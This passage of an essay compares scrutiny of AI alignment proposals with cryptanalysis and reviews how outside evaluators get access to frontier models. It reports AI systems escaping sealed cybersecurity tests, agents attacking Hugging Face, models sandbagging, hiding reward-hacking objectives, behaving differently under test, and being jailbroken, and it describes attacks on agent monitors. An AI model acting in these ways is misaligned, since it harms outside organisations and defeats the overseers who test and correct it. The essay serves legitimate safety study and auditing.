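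Other results were similar. A group at MIT and two members of the DeepMind team had compared the methods on 113 classification datasets and found that adding sparse autoencoders to a researcher's usual tools gave no consistent improvement. OpenAI had reported in 2024 that passing GPT-4's activations through its largest autoencoder made the model predict text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the features evidently left a lot out.

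The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority. It suspected that the field had invested too much in them, though it had found them helpful for spotting faults in datasets.

Some later replies concerned what the test covered. Kenny Peng and colleagues argued in June 2025 that sparse autoencoders are poor at acting on known concepts but good at discovering unknown ones. This is a fair point, since a linear probe needs labelled examples of the concept it is meant to detect. Anthropic continued with closely related methods and used them to trace how one of its models plans rhymes and does arithmetic. Although the DeepMind team had cut back on this work, it published a larger set of these tools for newer models in December 2025. At about the same time, it set out a more pragmatic approach to interpretability, in which researchers choose methods by their performance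 on measurable tasks.

The test was easier to interpret than most tests of alignment proposals because the linear probe supplied a threshold. A sparse autoencoder had to beat a method that takes little compute. The critics' salaries did not depend on the answer, since DeepMind could move them to other projects, whereas a small organisation founded to develop sparse autoencoders would have had much more to lose. Outsiders might never have learned of the result if DeepMind had preferred to keep it private.

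### Soares's verdicts on many plans

In July 2022, Nate Soares went through a long list of other people's research plans in a single forum post. He ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long been pessimistic about aligning advanced AI. Some of the plans were only months old, while Eric Drexler's plan to split AI into many narrow services dated from 2019.

Soares judged all the proposals against one problem, which he calls the sharp left turn. He expects that an AI system's abilities will at some point start to generalise far beyond its training, while whatever kept it aligned will not generalise with them. He compares this to human evolution, in which natural selection favoured people who had more children, but people then became clever enough to invent birth control.

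Soares objects to eliciting latent knowledge, a plan to train a second system to report what the main AI knows, so that developers can catch the main AI considering deception. He argues that after the sharp left turn, the main AI may gain most of its abilities from something other than the training process, so developers could not easily train the bad behaviour away. The second system may also become unable to read the main AI's concepts. If the second system became clever enough to keep up, developers would have to keep it honest too.

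He thinks supporters of most of the first nine plans either assume that the hard problem will not arise or try to avoid it. He thinks only John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, the idea that different minds will arrive at the same basic concepts, attacks the problem directly, but he doubts that it will succeed. He supports more interpretability research, but expects it to help some other plan rather than to be the solution.

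Soares wrote the researchers' side of each exchange himself, as a dialogue with an "imaginary" version of the researcher. He warned that he was probably misunderstanding the plans in important ways, apologised in advance and invited objections. He had argued with some of the researchers in person. He reports that Owen Cotton-Barratt, who worked on making AI truthful, needed prompting from him before defending the idea that truthfulness would generalise well. He calls one dialogue "a fairly straw version" of people with the intuitions of Richard Ngo or Rohin Shah. Their imaginary answer is that Soares is overconfident about the sharp left turn and that a little cleverness in training might be enough.

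Readers who expect a sharp left turn will find most of Soares's verdicts convincing, while those who don't will think he has refuted very little. Later in 2022, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind, where Shah worked, usefully broke the idea into separate claims that people could debate one at a time. But no experiment could settle the matter, because Soares's prediction was about AI systems that did not yet exist.

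Soares's post was quick, broad and open about being provisional, like the tally of attacks that appeared 30 hours after NIST posted its new signature schemes. But Ward Beullens could correct one of the tally's verdicts by looking at the code. The researchers Soares criticized could tell him that he had misdescribed their plans, but they could not show him that the plans would work.

### Three reviewers on the Alignment Forum

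In February 2021 Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret set out to give posts on the Alignment Forum something like the peer review that papers get in established fields. Shimi complained that people mostly commented on posts close to their own research, or used the comments to develop their own ideas. The three planned to review many posts in depth, ask authors and readers whether the reviews helped, and eventually write guidelines for an official review process. The Forum's staff supported the project, but it was unofficial.

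The reviewers asked readers to suggest posts, because their own choices would have favoured subjects they were comfortable with. They also wanted to learn whether any alignment researcher could usefully review any other's work, given how little the different approaches have in common.

Two full reviews followed. The March review covered Daniel Kokotajlo's post, from earlier that month, on what AI developers could build with a trillion times more computing power. The June review covered Abram Demski's agenda for teaching AI systems norms when no source of feedback is entirely reliable, which he had posted about seven months earlier. Kokotajlo's post is a forecasting argument, so Demski's agenda was the only proposal for aligning AI that the project reviewed.

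After that the reviews stopped, and it isn't clear why. The simplest guess is that careful reviewing took a lot of time and nobody was paying for it. By 2022 Shimi was running Refine, a programme for new alignment researchers. Collman also had other work in the field, and Barnes and Christiano credit him with helping to develop the rules of their debates. Two reviews in four months was a reasonable rate for three people with other work, but at that pace they would have needed about 12 years to cover each of Arb Research's 73 agendas once.

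The Alignment Journal is in some ways a second attempt at what Shimi and his colleagues tried, but it can review only what people submit, while they could review a post without its author submitting it.

### Critics of what an AI should aim at

Most criticism of alignment proposals concerns whether a method would make an AI pursue its intended goal, rather than what would happen if the AI did pursue it. In 2024 a small group argued that hardly anybody was asking the second question about powerful AI systems that would act on their own. They called this work alignment target analysis and wrote that no research project was dedicated to it.

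Their main example is coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, proposed in 2004. Roughly, the AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. In a later version, delegates representing each person negotiate in an imaginary parliament. The problem is that if the talks fail, a delegate chosen at random decides.

If one of a thousand delegates wants everybody else to suffer, and there is a one in a thousand chance that he gets his way if the talks collapse, the other 999 will give up a lot to prevent a collapse. The more harm he wants, the more they will concede. A delegate who only wants to be left alone can't win concessions this way. The rules therefore give the most power to the cruellest people, which is the opposite of what anybody intended.

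The flaw went unnoticed for years, although the proposal was prominent and the argument takes only a paragraph. In 2023, Yudkowsky added a description of the flaw to his account of the idea, which makes it much less likely that somebody will build this version by mistake. The group also points to a different proposal from 2023 with similar rules and related problems.

People who think this work can wait usually argue that developers should first build AI that follows instructions, then use it to help decide on more ambitious goals. The group replies that an assistant good enough to help would already have to contain many assumptions about what people want and how to settle their disagreements. It also doubts that governments or companies in control of such AI would take the time they needed. The reply is partly convincing, but how urgent the work is depends on whether anyone will build an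 autonomous AI with a fixed goal, and the large developers mostly train their models to follow written rules and users' instructions.

The group's claim that nobody has a dedicated project probably still holds in the narrow sense it meant. Arb Research's 2025 review includes work on whose values AI systems should follow and how to combine them, but the people doing that work mostly develop their own proposals. The "anti-literature review" submitted to the Alignment Journal comes closest to being an exception, but it concerns methods of control, not the choice of goal. One of the Alignment Project grants that UK AISI's announcement does not describe could also be an exception. Even so, a handful of critics has already removed one bad target, so even a small dedicated project could be useful.

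### How much five cases can show

These cases cannot show how often flaws go unnoticed, because each is included only because somebody wrote about it. Proposals that nobody criticised are missing, as is criticism that companies kept to themselves. Bernstein could calculate a failure rate for the post-quantum contest because he had a list of every entry, including the ones that nobody had attacked successfully. To do the same for alignment, somebody would have to take every proposal published in, say, 2021 and find out what had happened to each.

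Even these few cases show that alignment researchers sometimes publish evidence against their own methods, as Christiano and the DeepMind team did, and that criticism on forums isn't always superficial. The obfuscated arguments problem first appeared on a forum and led to two theoretical papers. The cases also suggest, but can't establish, that criticism has more effect when it comes with a theorem or a competing method that takes little compute. The linear probes and the error in the debate theorem both quickly led to changes, while Soares's much broader objections left people arguing about his premise.

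The effects of money are harder to separate from those of the critics' position. Most of the paid critics worked for organisations that were also developing the proposals. They had time, knowledge and, at DeepMind, access to the company's own models. The unpaid reviewers were independent but stopped after four months.

| Case | Critics | Who paid | Where it appeared | Time after the proposal | What they showed | What the proposers did next |
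|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Barnes and Christiano, supporters of the method | OpenAI, at least for Barnes | Forum post | About 2.5 years | Liars can build arguments whose flaw neither side can find | Published new rules in 2024 and 2025, which need extra assumptions |
| Sparse autoencoders | DeepMind's interpretability team, which had built many of them | Google DeepMind | Blog post | About 1.5 years | Simple probes detected harmful requests better | Gave the research lower priority, but released more tools later |
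| Many plans at once | Soares | MIRI | Forum post | From months to about 3 years | An argument, with no test, that most plans avoid the hardest problem | Disputed the premise; none is known to have dropped a plan over it |
| Alignment Forum reviews | Shimi, Collman and Perret | No known sponsor | Forum posts | From under a month to about 7 months | Detailed comments on two posts, one of them an alignment proposal | No known change to either post's main ideas |
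| Alignment targets | A small group of forum writers | Not known | Forum posts | Many years | Negotiation rules that favour people who want to hurt others | Yudkowsky added a warning to his own account in 2023 |

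## What developers let outside critics see

Google DeepMind's researchers could compare sparse autoencoders with linear probes on the company's own models because they worked there. Critics elsewhere can usually examine only what a developer shows them.

Cryptanalysts rarely lack access to the design they are checking. NIST can safely post a cipher's full specification because only the key has to stay secret. If somebody steals the key, the user picks a new one and keeps using the same cipher.

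An AI model has no equivalent of a cipher's key. Training produces the model's weights, billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone who has them can run the model, copy it or retrain it to ignore its safeguards. Some developers publish their weights anyway, but the companies with the most capable models, known as frontier models, mostly keep theirs secret. They also disclose little about training. OpenAI wrote that the data for its o3 and o4-mini models included public information and information from partners, users and its own trainers. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) judged in its *OpenAI Transparency Report* that this left it unclear how OpenAI had acquired the data.

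Alignment proposals are often as public as ciphers. Anyone can read the rules of debate, for example, and look for ways a debater could cheat. But only the developer can show whether it followed a published method when it trained a particular model, and how the method affected that model.

### What each level of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that critics who can only ask a model questions and read its answers will miss serious faults. The paper distinguishes levels of access that allow different kinds of criticism. One co-author, Marius Hobbhahn, runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception.

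| Access | What critics can examine | What they can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers | Whether it misbehaves in the situations they thought to try |
| Grey-box | Some extra output, such as the probabilities it gave to other words | How close it came to answering differently |
| White-box | Weights and internal activations | Which inputs are likeliest to make it fail, and whether training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it |
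| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and internal test results | Whether the developer trained and tested it as claimed |

A critic who has the model's weights can calculate how a small change to the input would alter the output, instead of guessing from the answers alone, and can keep making changes that bring the model closer to a failure. The critic can also briefly retrain a copy of the model. If a dangerous ability comes back quickly, the original training had not removed it.

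*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit, because it gives evidence about the system itself rather than a description of it. Critics can try new situations and repeat tests as often as they like, without needing a theory of how the model works. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That would hold for a simple program, but a model that can detect when it is being tested may behave better during the test.

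Some criticism of debate needs very little access. Carro and colleagues only needed AI systems to argue in front of judges, which they could arrange by sending questions to commercial models. Guan and Hou wanted to train the debaters, which requires access to the weights, so they used a very small model that anyone can download. Larger open models exist, so cost probably affected their choice too. But nobody outside a frontier developer could have run their experiment on a frontier model.

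Critics cannot settle a claim about training through questioning alone. To check a developer's assurance that it never rewarded a model for deceiving people, for example, they would need the training records.

Researchers have since run an experiment with several teams of auditors to test how much the deeper levels of access help. Casper and colleagues also suggest ways to grant white-box access without handing over the weights. Auditors could work through a special interface or at the developer's offices, under a contract that makes them liable for leaks.

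### Terms of use and legal protection

Anyone can attack a cipher on their own computer without telling its designer. An outsider who wants to test a commercial model generally has to open an account with the developer and accept terms that often forbid the behaviour the tester wants to provoke. A researcher trying to make a model give dangerous advice can look just like a customer who wants the advice.

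*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, published in March 2024 by Shayne Longpre and 22 co-authors, proposes two voluntary commitments for AI developers. Under a legal safe harbor, a developer would not take legal action against researchers who tested its models in good faith and followed established rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. Under a technical safe harbor, it would not close their accounts. The accompanying open letter, quoted in DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024), also asked companies to let independent reviewers decide on researchers' applications, since a company that decides itself can choose its own evaluators.

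Meta and Anthropic already offered some legal protection, but each reserved the right to judge at its "sole discretion" whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and his co-authors consider this discretion the most important thing to change. Researchers especially need protection after publishing a result that embarrasses the company, which is when it is least inclined to think well of them.

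Companies also enforce their terms against each other. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its Claude models in the summer of 2025 because its commercial terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing services. According to ITZine's *Anthropic ограничила доступ OpenAI к своим ИИ-моделям Claude*, based on a Wired report, Anthropic said OpenAI would keep its access for benchmarking and safety evaluation. OpenAI called its use of Claude standard industry practice. The exception for safety work was sensible, but Anthropic could have chosen not to make it.

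Evaluators who work with a developer's cooperation usually sign a contract. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a protection against blind spots. According to a summary of the post by Stan Ventures, a marketing company, the assessors sign confidentiality agreements and OpenAI reviews their drafts. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract under which evaluators may not publish confidential information without the developer's consent. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), which collects companies' answers to questions about their safety practices, one developer mentioned sharing a model with outside organisations but preferred not to name them, so readers cannot judge those testers.

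Governments have no guaranteed access either. In 2026 UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a single technique that gets past the model's safeguards on many different requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own tests confirmed this, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI could not properly test the final version. A few months later Anthropic, which had worked with the institute before, declined to let it test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to a Financial Times report cited in Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026).

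In NIST's contests, by contrast, designers who repair a scheme after an attack, as SNOVA's did, have to publish the new version.

### Why developers restrict access

Anthropic says it redacted parts of its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 because some passages would directly help people misuse the model and others would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. It let its technical staff and some outside reviewers read the full text, and asked reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate.

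Security is a reasonable worry because attackers also target evaluators. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. METR (2026), its February account of how it protects confidential information, describes round-the-clock alerts and outside security advisers. A university group testing a model for one paper is unlikely to have similar protections.

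Outside tests can also do damage directly. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got out of supposedly sealed cybersecurity tests and into the systems of real organisations. The company paused external cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models. According to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*, it later resumed them with new requirements for the outside testers. Cryptographers have never needed such rules, because a cipher cannot do anything to the person attacking it or to anyone else.

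Trade secrets are the hardest reason to assess, because the same facts can matter to competitors and to critics. Someone trying to explain why a model lies might need to know how the company trained it, which a rival would also want to know. One person familiar with past dealings between companies and evaluators told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. Unless someone independent has read a blacked-out paragraph, outsiders cannot tell whether the company was protecting its business or its reputation.

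Developers can also learn more than they should from evaluators. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that people worry about the security of the developer's system and overlook the evaluators' privacy. A cryptanalyst can keep his notes private until he publishes, but an evaluator who tests a model on the developer's servers may be giving the developer the test questions. The developer could then train the next model to answer those questions well without fixing the fault they were meant to reveal.

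### Three outside reviews

METR has the longest record of reviewing developers' safety claims. Beth Barnes founded it as a project inside the Alignment Research Center, Paul Christiano's non-profit. She and Christiano had earlier reported the problem of obfuscated arguments in debate.

METR's first review of this kind, in October 2025, concerned sabotage, in which a model uses its access to an organisation's systems to undermine that organisation. METR (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible". According to the full review (METR, 2025), Anthropic provided the unredacted report and sample data from its alignment tests, answered written questions, let METR interview staff and shared a draft critique by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

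METR repeated the exercise for Claude Opus 4.6, reading the 11 February 2026 version of Anthropic's report and publishing its review on 12 March. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR produced two versions of the review because Anthropic was still revising the report, and it also assessed the redactions, including whether it agreed with the reasons for them (METR 2026, the review of the March version). According to an AI-written summary on the news site PulseAugur, METR again agreed that the risk was low. But METR was concerned that Claude might recognise tests and behave differently in them, and that Anthropic might have missed some misbehaviour.

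The next review was less favourable. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic also argued that models that automate AI research posed little catastrophic risk. METR judged in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to change the public version along lines the two had discussed. So an evaluator that depends on a company for access can publish an unwelcome verdict, at least when the fault lies in the company's argument and the company is willing to correct it.

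These reviews test an argument in a document. METR has also done something closer to cryptanalysis, attacking safeguards that other people designed, in the form the companies used. One of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI, with a similar result.

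In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published their findings on 27 August. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that each company relaxed some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. Ordinary customers could not have got this access, but it was still essentially black-box.

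Anthropic found that o3 and o4-mini were as well aligned as its own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed some worrying behaviour, especially around misuse. Both companies' models were sometimes sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI found that Claude 4 models were good at putting a developer's instructions above a user's and recognising what they didn't know, but did less well against attempts to get round their training. The Claude models' results on tests for scheming varied widely.

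The two companies were rivals, so they had a motive to find faults, as the competing teams in NIST's contests did. But neither stood to lose much, and both could say that a newer model, released after the tests, had already improved.

The third review was METR's investigation of a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two people from METR and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They had at most 18 person-days on site for about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long.

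The original agreement was for two days. On the first two visits the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that the data might be incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts selected by a simpler rule. They think the extra data greatly improved the report. If they had published after the first visit, they would not have known how much they were missing.

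OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and added one of its seven questions. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The investigators could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI said it had cut off its own researchers' access too. The Decoder reports that METR wants anyone investigating a serious incident to be able to run the models and study their training data.

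METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models, eight times the largest SIKE prize. It needed the models because there were too many transcripts for people to read in the time available, so the investigators had AI agents do much of the reading. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident, and they made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking interfered with the analysis until the company provided a version of the model without them.

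OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. The private version contained over 100 extracts from the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 to appear word for word. METR paraphrased some of the others and stated that, apart from the redactions it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

### The pledges of September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators would have access like an employee's and could publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised "employee-like access". Later that month, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed an accord at the White House that included working with an independent evaluator. The accord is voluntary, and NPR's *This is how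 evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) took it as a sign that the government had no plans to regulate for now.

The companies and evaluators then had to agree on terms. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict editorial control over what the evaluators published. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals, and one idea was to have company staff watch the evaluators work. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over whole reports. More than 200 researchers signed a letter asking that evaluators control their own findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation.

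Under terms Anthropic announced on 15 October, six METR staff received company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text.

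OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table compares the arrangements at the two companies.

| Evaluator | Host | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff, close to employee access | No veto; narrow redactions |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Narrow | Needs Anthropic's approval |
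| Faculty | Anthropic | Tests of models and safeguards | Undecided in October | Undecided in October |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months; approved employees only | Two reports; OpenAI may redact evidence |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Model internals | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |
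| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from that run, and its records | OpenAI may redact confidential information |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | Nothing on models OpenAI has not released |

Only METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes close to what Amodei and Altman had promised. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four conditions that Anthropic set for evaluators of frontier models: expertise, independence, enough access and freedom to publish. SecureBio doesn't meet the last condition because it needs approval to publish, though Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights. Faculty's independence is questionable because it belongs to the consultancy Accenture, which runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic is paying for the work,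 as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out.

OpenAI gives the evaluators deep but narrow access. Apollo, for example, can see training data, code and intermediate versions of models, which it needs to test OpenAI's claim that training did not encourage models to subvert their safeguards. This is the outside-the-box access that Casper and colleagues wanted. But it covers only the models, periods and questions OpenAI has agreed to, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). OpenAI has also promised not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable.

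The limits on talking to employees may matter more. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, saying that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would probably make employees hesitate to report anything awkward. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

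OpenAI answers that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. That may happen, since Transluce already plans a second study in early 2027. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but noted that none of them would check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

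Critics became more suspicious after OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October for what it said were breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Korbak had been the technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face incident. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators who depend on conversations with staff will learn less.

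By early November METR had published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. Apollo's four months at OpenAI will run into 2027, so it is too soon to tell whether the narrower terms there will keep important findings out of its reports.

### Depending on the company under review

Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". This is usually hard to demonstrate, since a critic who softened a report to keep access would not advertise it. METR and Redwood were unusually frank in their August report. They wrote that they knew a harsh investigation might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this had affected their judgement calls about drafting and redactions. They stand by their substantive conclusions, but readers cannot see which judgement calls might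 have gone the other way.

METR is one of the few evaluators that can afford to refuse developers' money. According to its *Featured Research*, it accepts access to models and free use of them but no payment. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University quoted by CNBC, thinks evaluators still need a viable business model. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

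METR's funding does not entitle it to access. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and can end or narrow an arrangement that becomes uncomfortable. Anthropic compares its arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but those examiners work for the government and a bank cannot dismiss them.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and agreed in advance that they would have no right to approve the public report. Because all four competitors took part, none had to worry that it alone would look bad.

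A state can also demand information by suing. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging some 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Courts can order a company to hand over internal documents, including the kind of messages that its embedded evaluators may not read. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and the lawyers who get the documents will look for evidence of liability rather than the reason an alignment method failed.

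## Experiments on auditors and on AI systems as critics

The agreements between developers and evaluators differ in too many ways to show how much access matters. A cleaner test is to plant a fault in a model, give several teams different access, and see which teams find it.

### Auditing games

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported such a test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then trained it further not to admit to that objective. The objective was a form of reward hacking, getting high scores by exploiting mistakes in the scoring instead of doing what the scorer wanted. Four teams who did not know the objective investigated the model. Three found it, and the fourth, which had only black-box access, did not.

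In an auditing game like this, the organisers know the right answer and can mark each team against it, much as Microsoft could check a solution to its SIKE challenge, but nobody has a known answer against which to mark an audit of a real model.

The result fits the argument by Casper and colleagues that black-box access is not enough, but it is weak evidence. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would be a one-in-four chance that it was the black-box team. That team may also have been less skilled. The only model in the game had a hidden objective, so no team could lose by reporting one in a model that had none. The game does show that auditors can sometimes find an objective that a model has been trained to hide.

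*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added harmless decoys to the models being audited. A model sandbags when it does worse on a test than it could, which might hide a dangerous ability. The organisers, from UK AISI, Anthropic and the research non-profit FAR.AI, trained two models that sandbagged and three decoys. A team of three or four auditors had 160 person-hours to tell them apart. They could study the models' answers and internal activations but could not retrain the models. They classified one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and labelling all three decoys as sandbaggers.

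The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They found the sandbagging model they had missed, but still misclassified three of the five models. Calling every model honest would have been more accurate. They had 240 person-hours in total, more than METR and Redwood had on site at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack.

This game had a clear threshold for success, which most tests of alignment proposals lack. To win, the auditors had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging and no more than 50% confident that any decoy was, and they had to give evidence a referee could follow. But Taylor and colleagues point out that they had one team of auditors and ten models, including five from a practice game, which is too few to estimate how often auditors would catch a sandbagger. They also trained the sandbaggers to escape detection, and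 a model that learned to sandbag by accident might be easier to catch.

People who have learned a model's hidden behaviour can't be tested on that model again. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. They made 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The agent audited every version 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of about 11,600 audits. It named ten suspected behaviours at the end of each audit and succeeded if any of them was right.

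The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with only the abilities of an ordinary chat window, and 58.0% of the time with the best black-box tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied prompts. Tools for looking inside the model helped with some versions and made things worse with others, and on average they did worse than the best black-box tools.

This seems to contradict the result of the 2025 game, but the two tests are quite different. The black-box tools in AuditBench give more control over the input than a chat window does, and none of the 13 tool sets let the agent read the training data. The agent also used some tools badly, and it never tried one of them in two-thirds of the audits that offered it. A skilled human might have learned more from the same access.

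The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3% on the easiest kind of model and 22.2% on the hardest, although both kinds had the same 14 behaviours. Nobody knows which kind a flawed frontier model would resemble, so it is hard to know how much evidence a clean audit provides. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden fault, and an auditor would notice it 35.5% of the time and never raises false alarms. If the auditor finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls only to about 6.7%.

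False alarms would be common too. The agent made ten guesses in each audit, and at least nine of them were not the behaviour the researchers had planted. A developer who did not know the answer would have to investigate all ten.

### AI feedback for human reviewers

AuditBench tests whether an AI system can find faults in a model, but many critics of alignment work have to find faults in a written argument. Machine learning conferences, which are short of good reviewers, have already tried using AI systems to help with reviewing.

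*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at ICLR 2025. The researchers randomly chose about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews to receive feedback from a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5. The system looked for vague complaints, questions that the submission already answered and unprofessional remarks, then privately suggested changes to the reviewer. Only 18,946 reviews received feedback, because some needed none and some of the suggestions failed automatic quality checks.

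Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Two researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues took these 100 from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the sample favors the feedback. Papers with at least one review chosen for feedback had an acceptance rate of 32.3%, compared with 30.8% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

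The feedback cost about 50 cents a review, so any conference could afford it. Thakkar and colleagues designed the system not to suggest new criticisms, so it did not add critics. It also rarely told reviewers that they had misunderstood a paper, because it could do so only when it was certain and could quote the relevant passage. The trial shows that AI feedback can make human criticism clearer, but it did not measure whether reviewers caught more mistakes.

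AAAI, another large AI conference, let an AI system write whole reviews, and the Alignment Journal's blog summarises the results. All 22,977 papers that went to full review for the 2026 conference received one AI review, clearly labelled and without a score, at a cost of under $1 each. In 5,834 survey responses, authors, reviewers and conference officials rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures, including finding technical errors. Of the reviewers, 46.6% said the AI review caught something that people would struggle to catch, 49.4% said it missed something that people would catch, and 13.8% said it changed their evaluation. Respondents complained most about the AI's weak judgement of whether a paper was new or important.

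These are opinions from people who chose to answer. The AAAI researchers also tested their system on known errors, using a language model to insert one error at a time into copies of 120 accepted papers. On average, the system's detection rate was 21 percentage points higher than that of a single prompt to a language model. Errors inserted by one language model may be unusually easy for another to notice, but the method is promising because anyone could repeat it with alignment papers.

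### The Alignment Journal's plans

The Alignment Journal does not intend to ban AI systems from reviewing. Its editors expect alignment researchers to use them anyway. If this causes harm, they would rather change the incentives than police the use of AI. They want to spend their effort on tools that authors and reviewers could not easily set up themselves.

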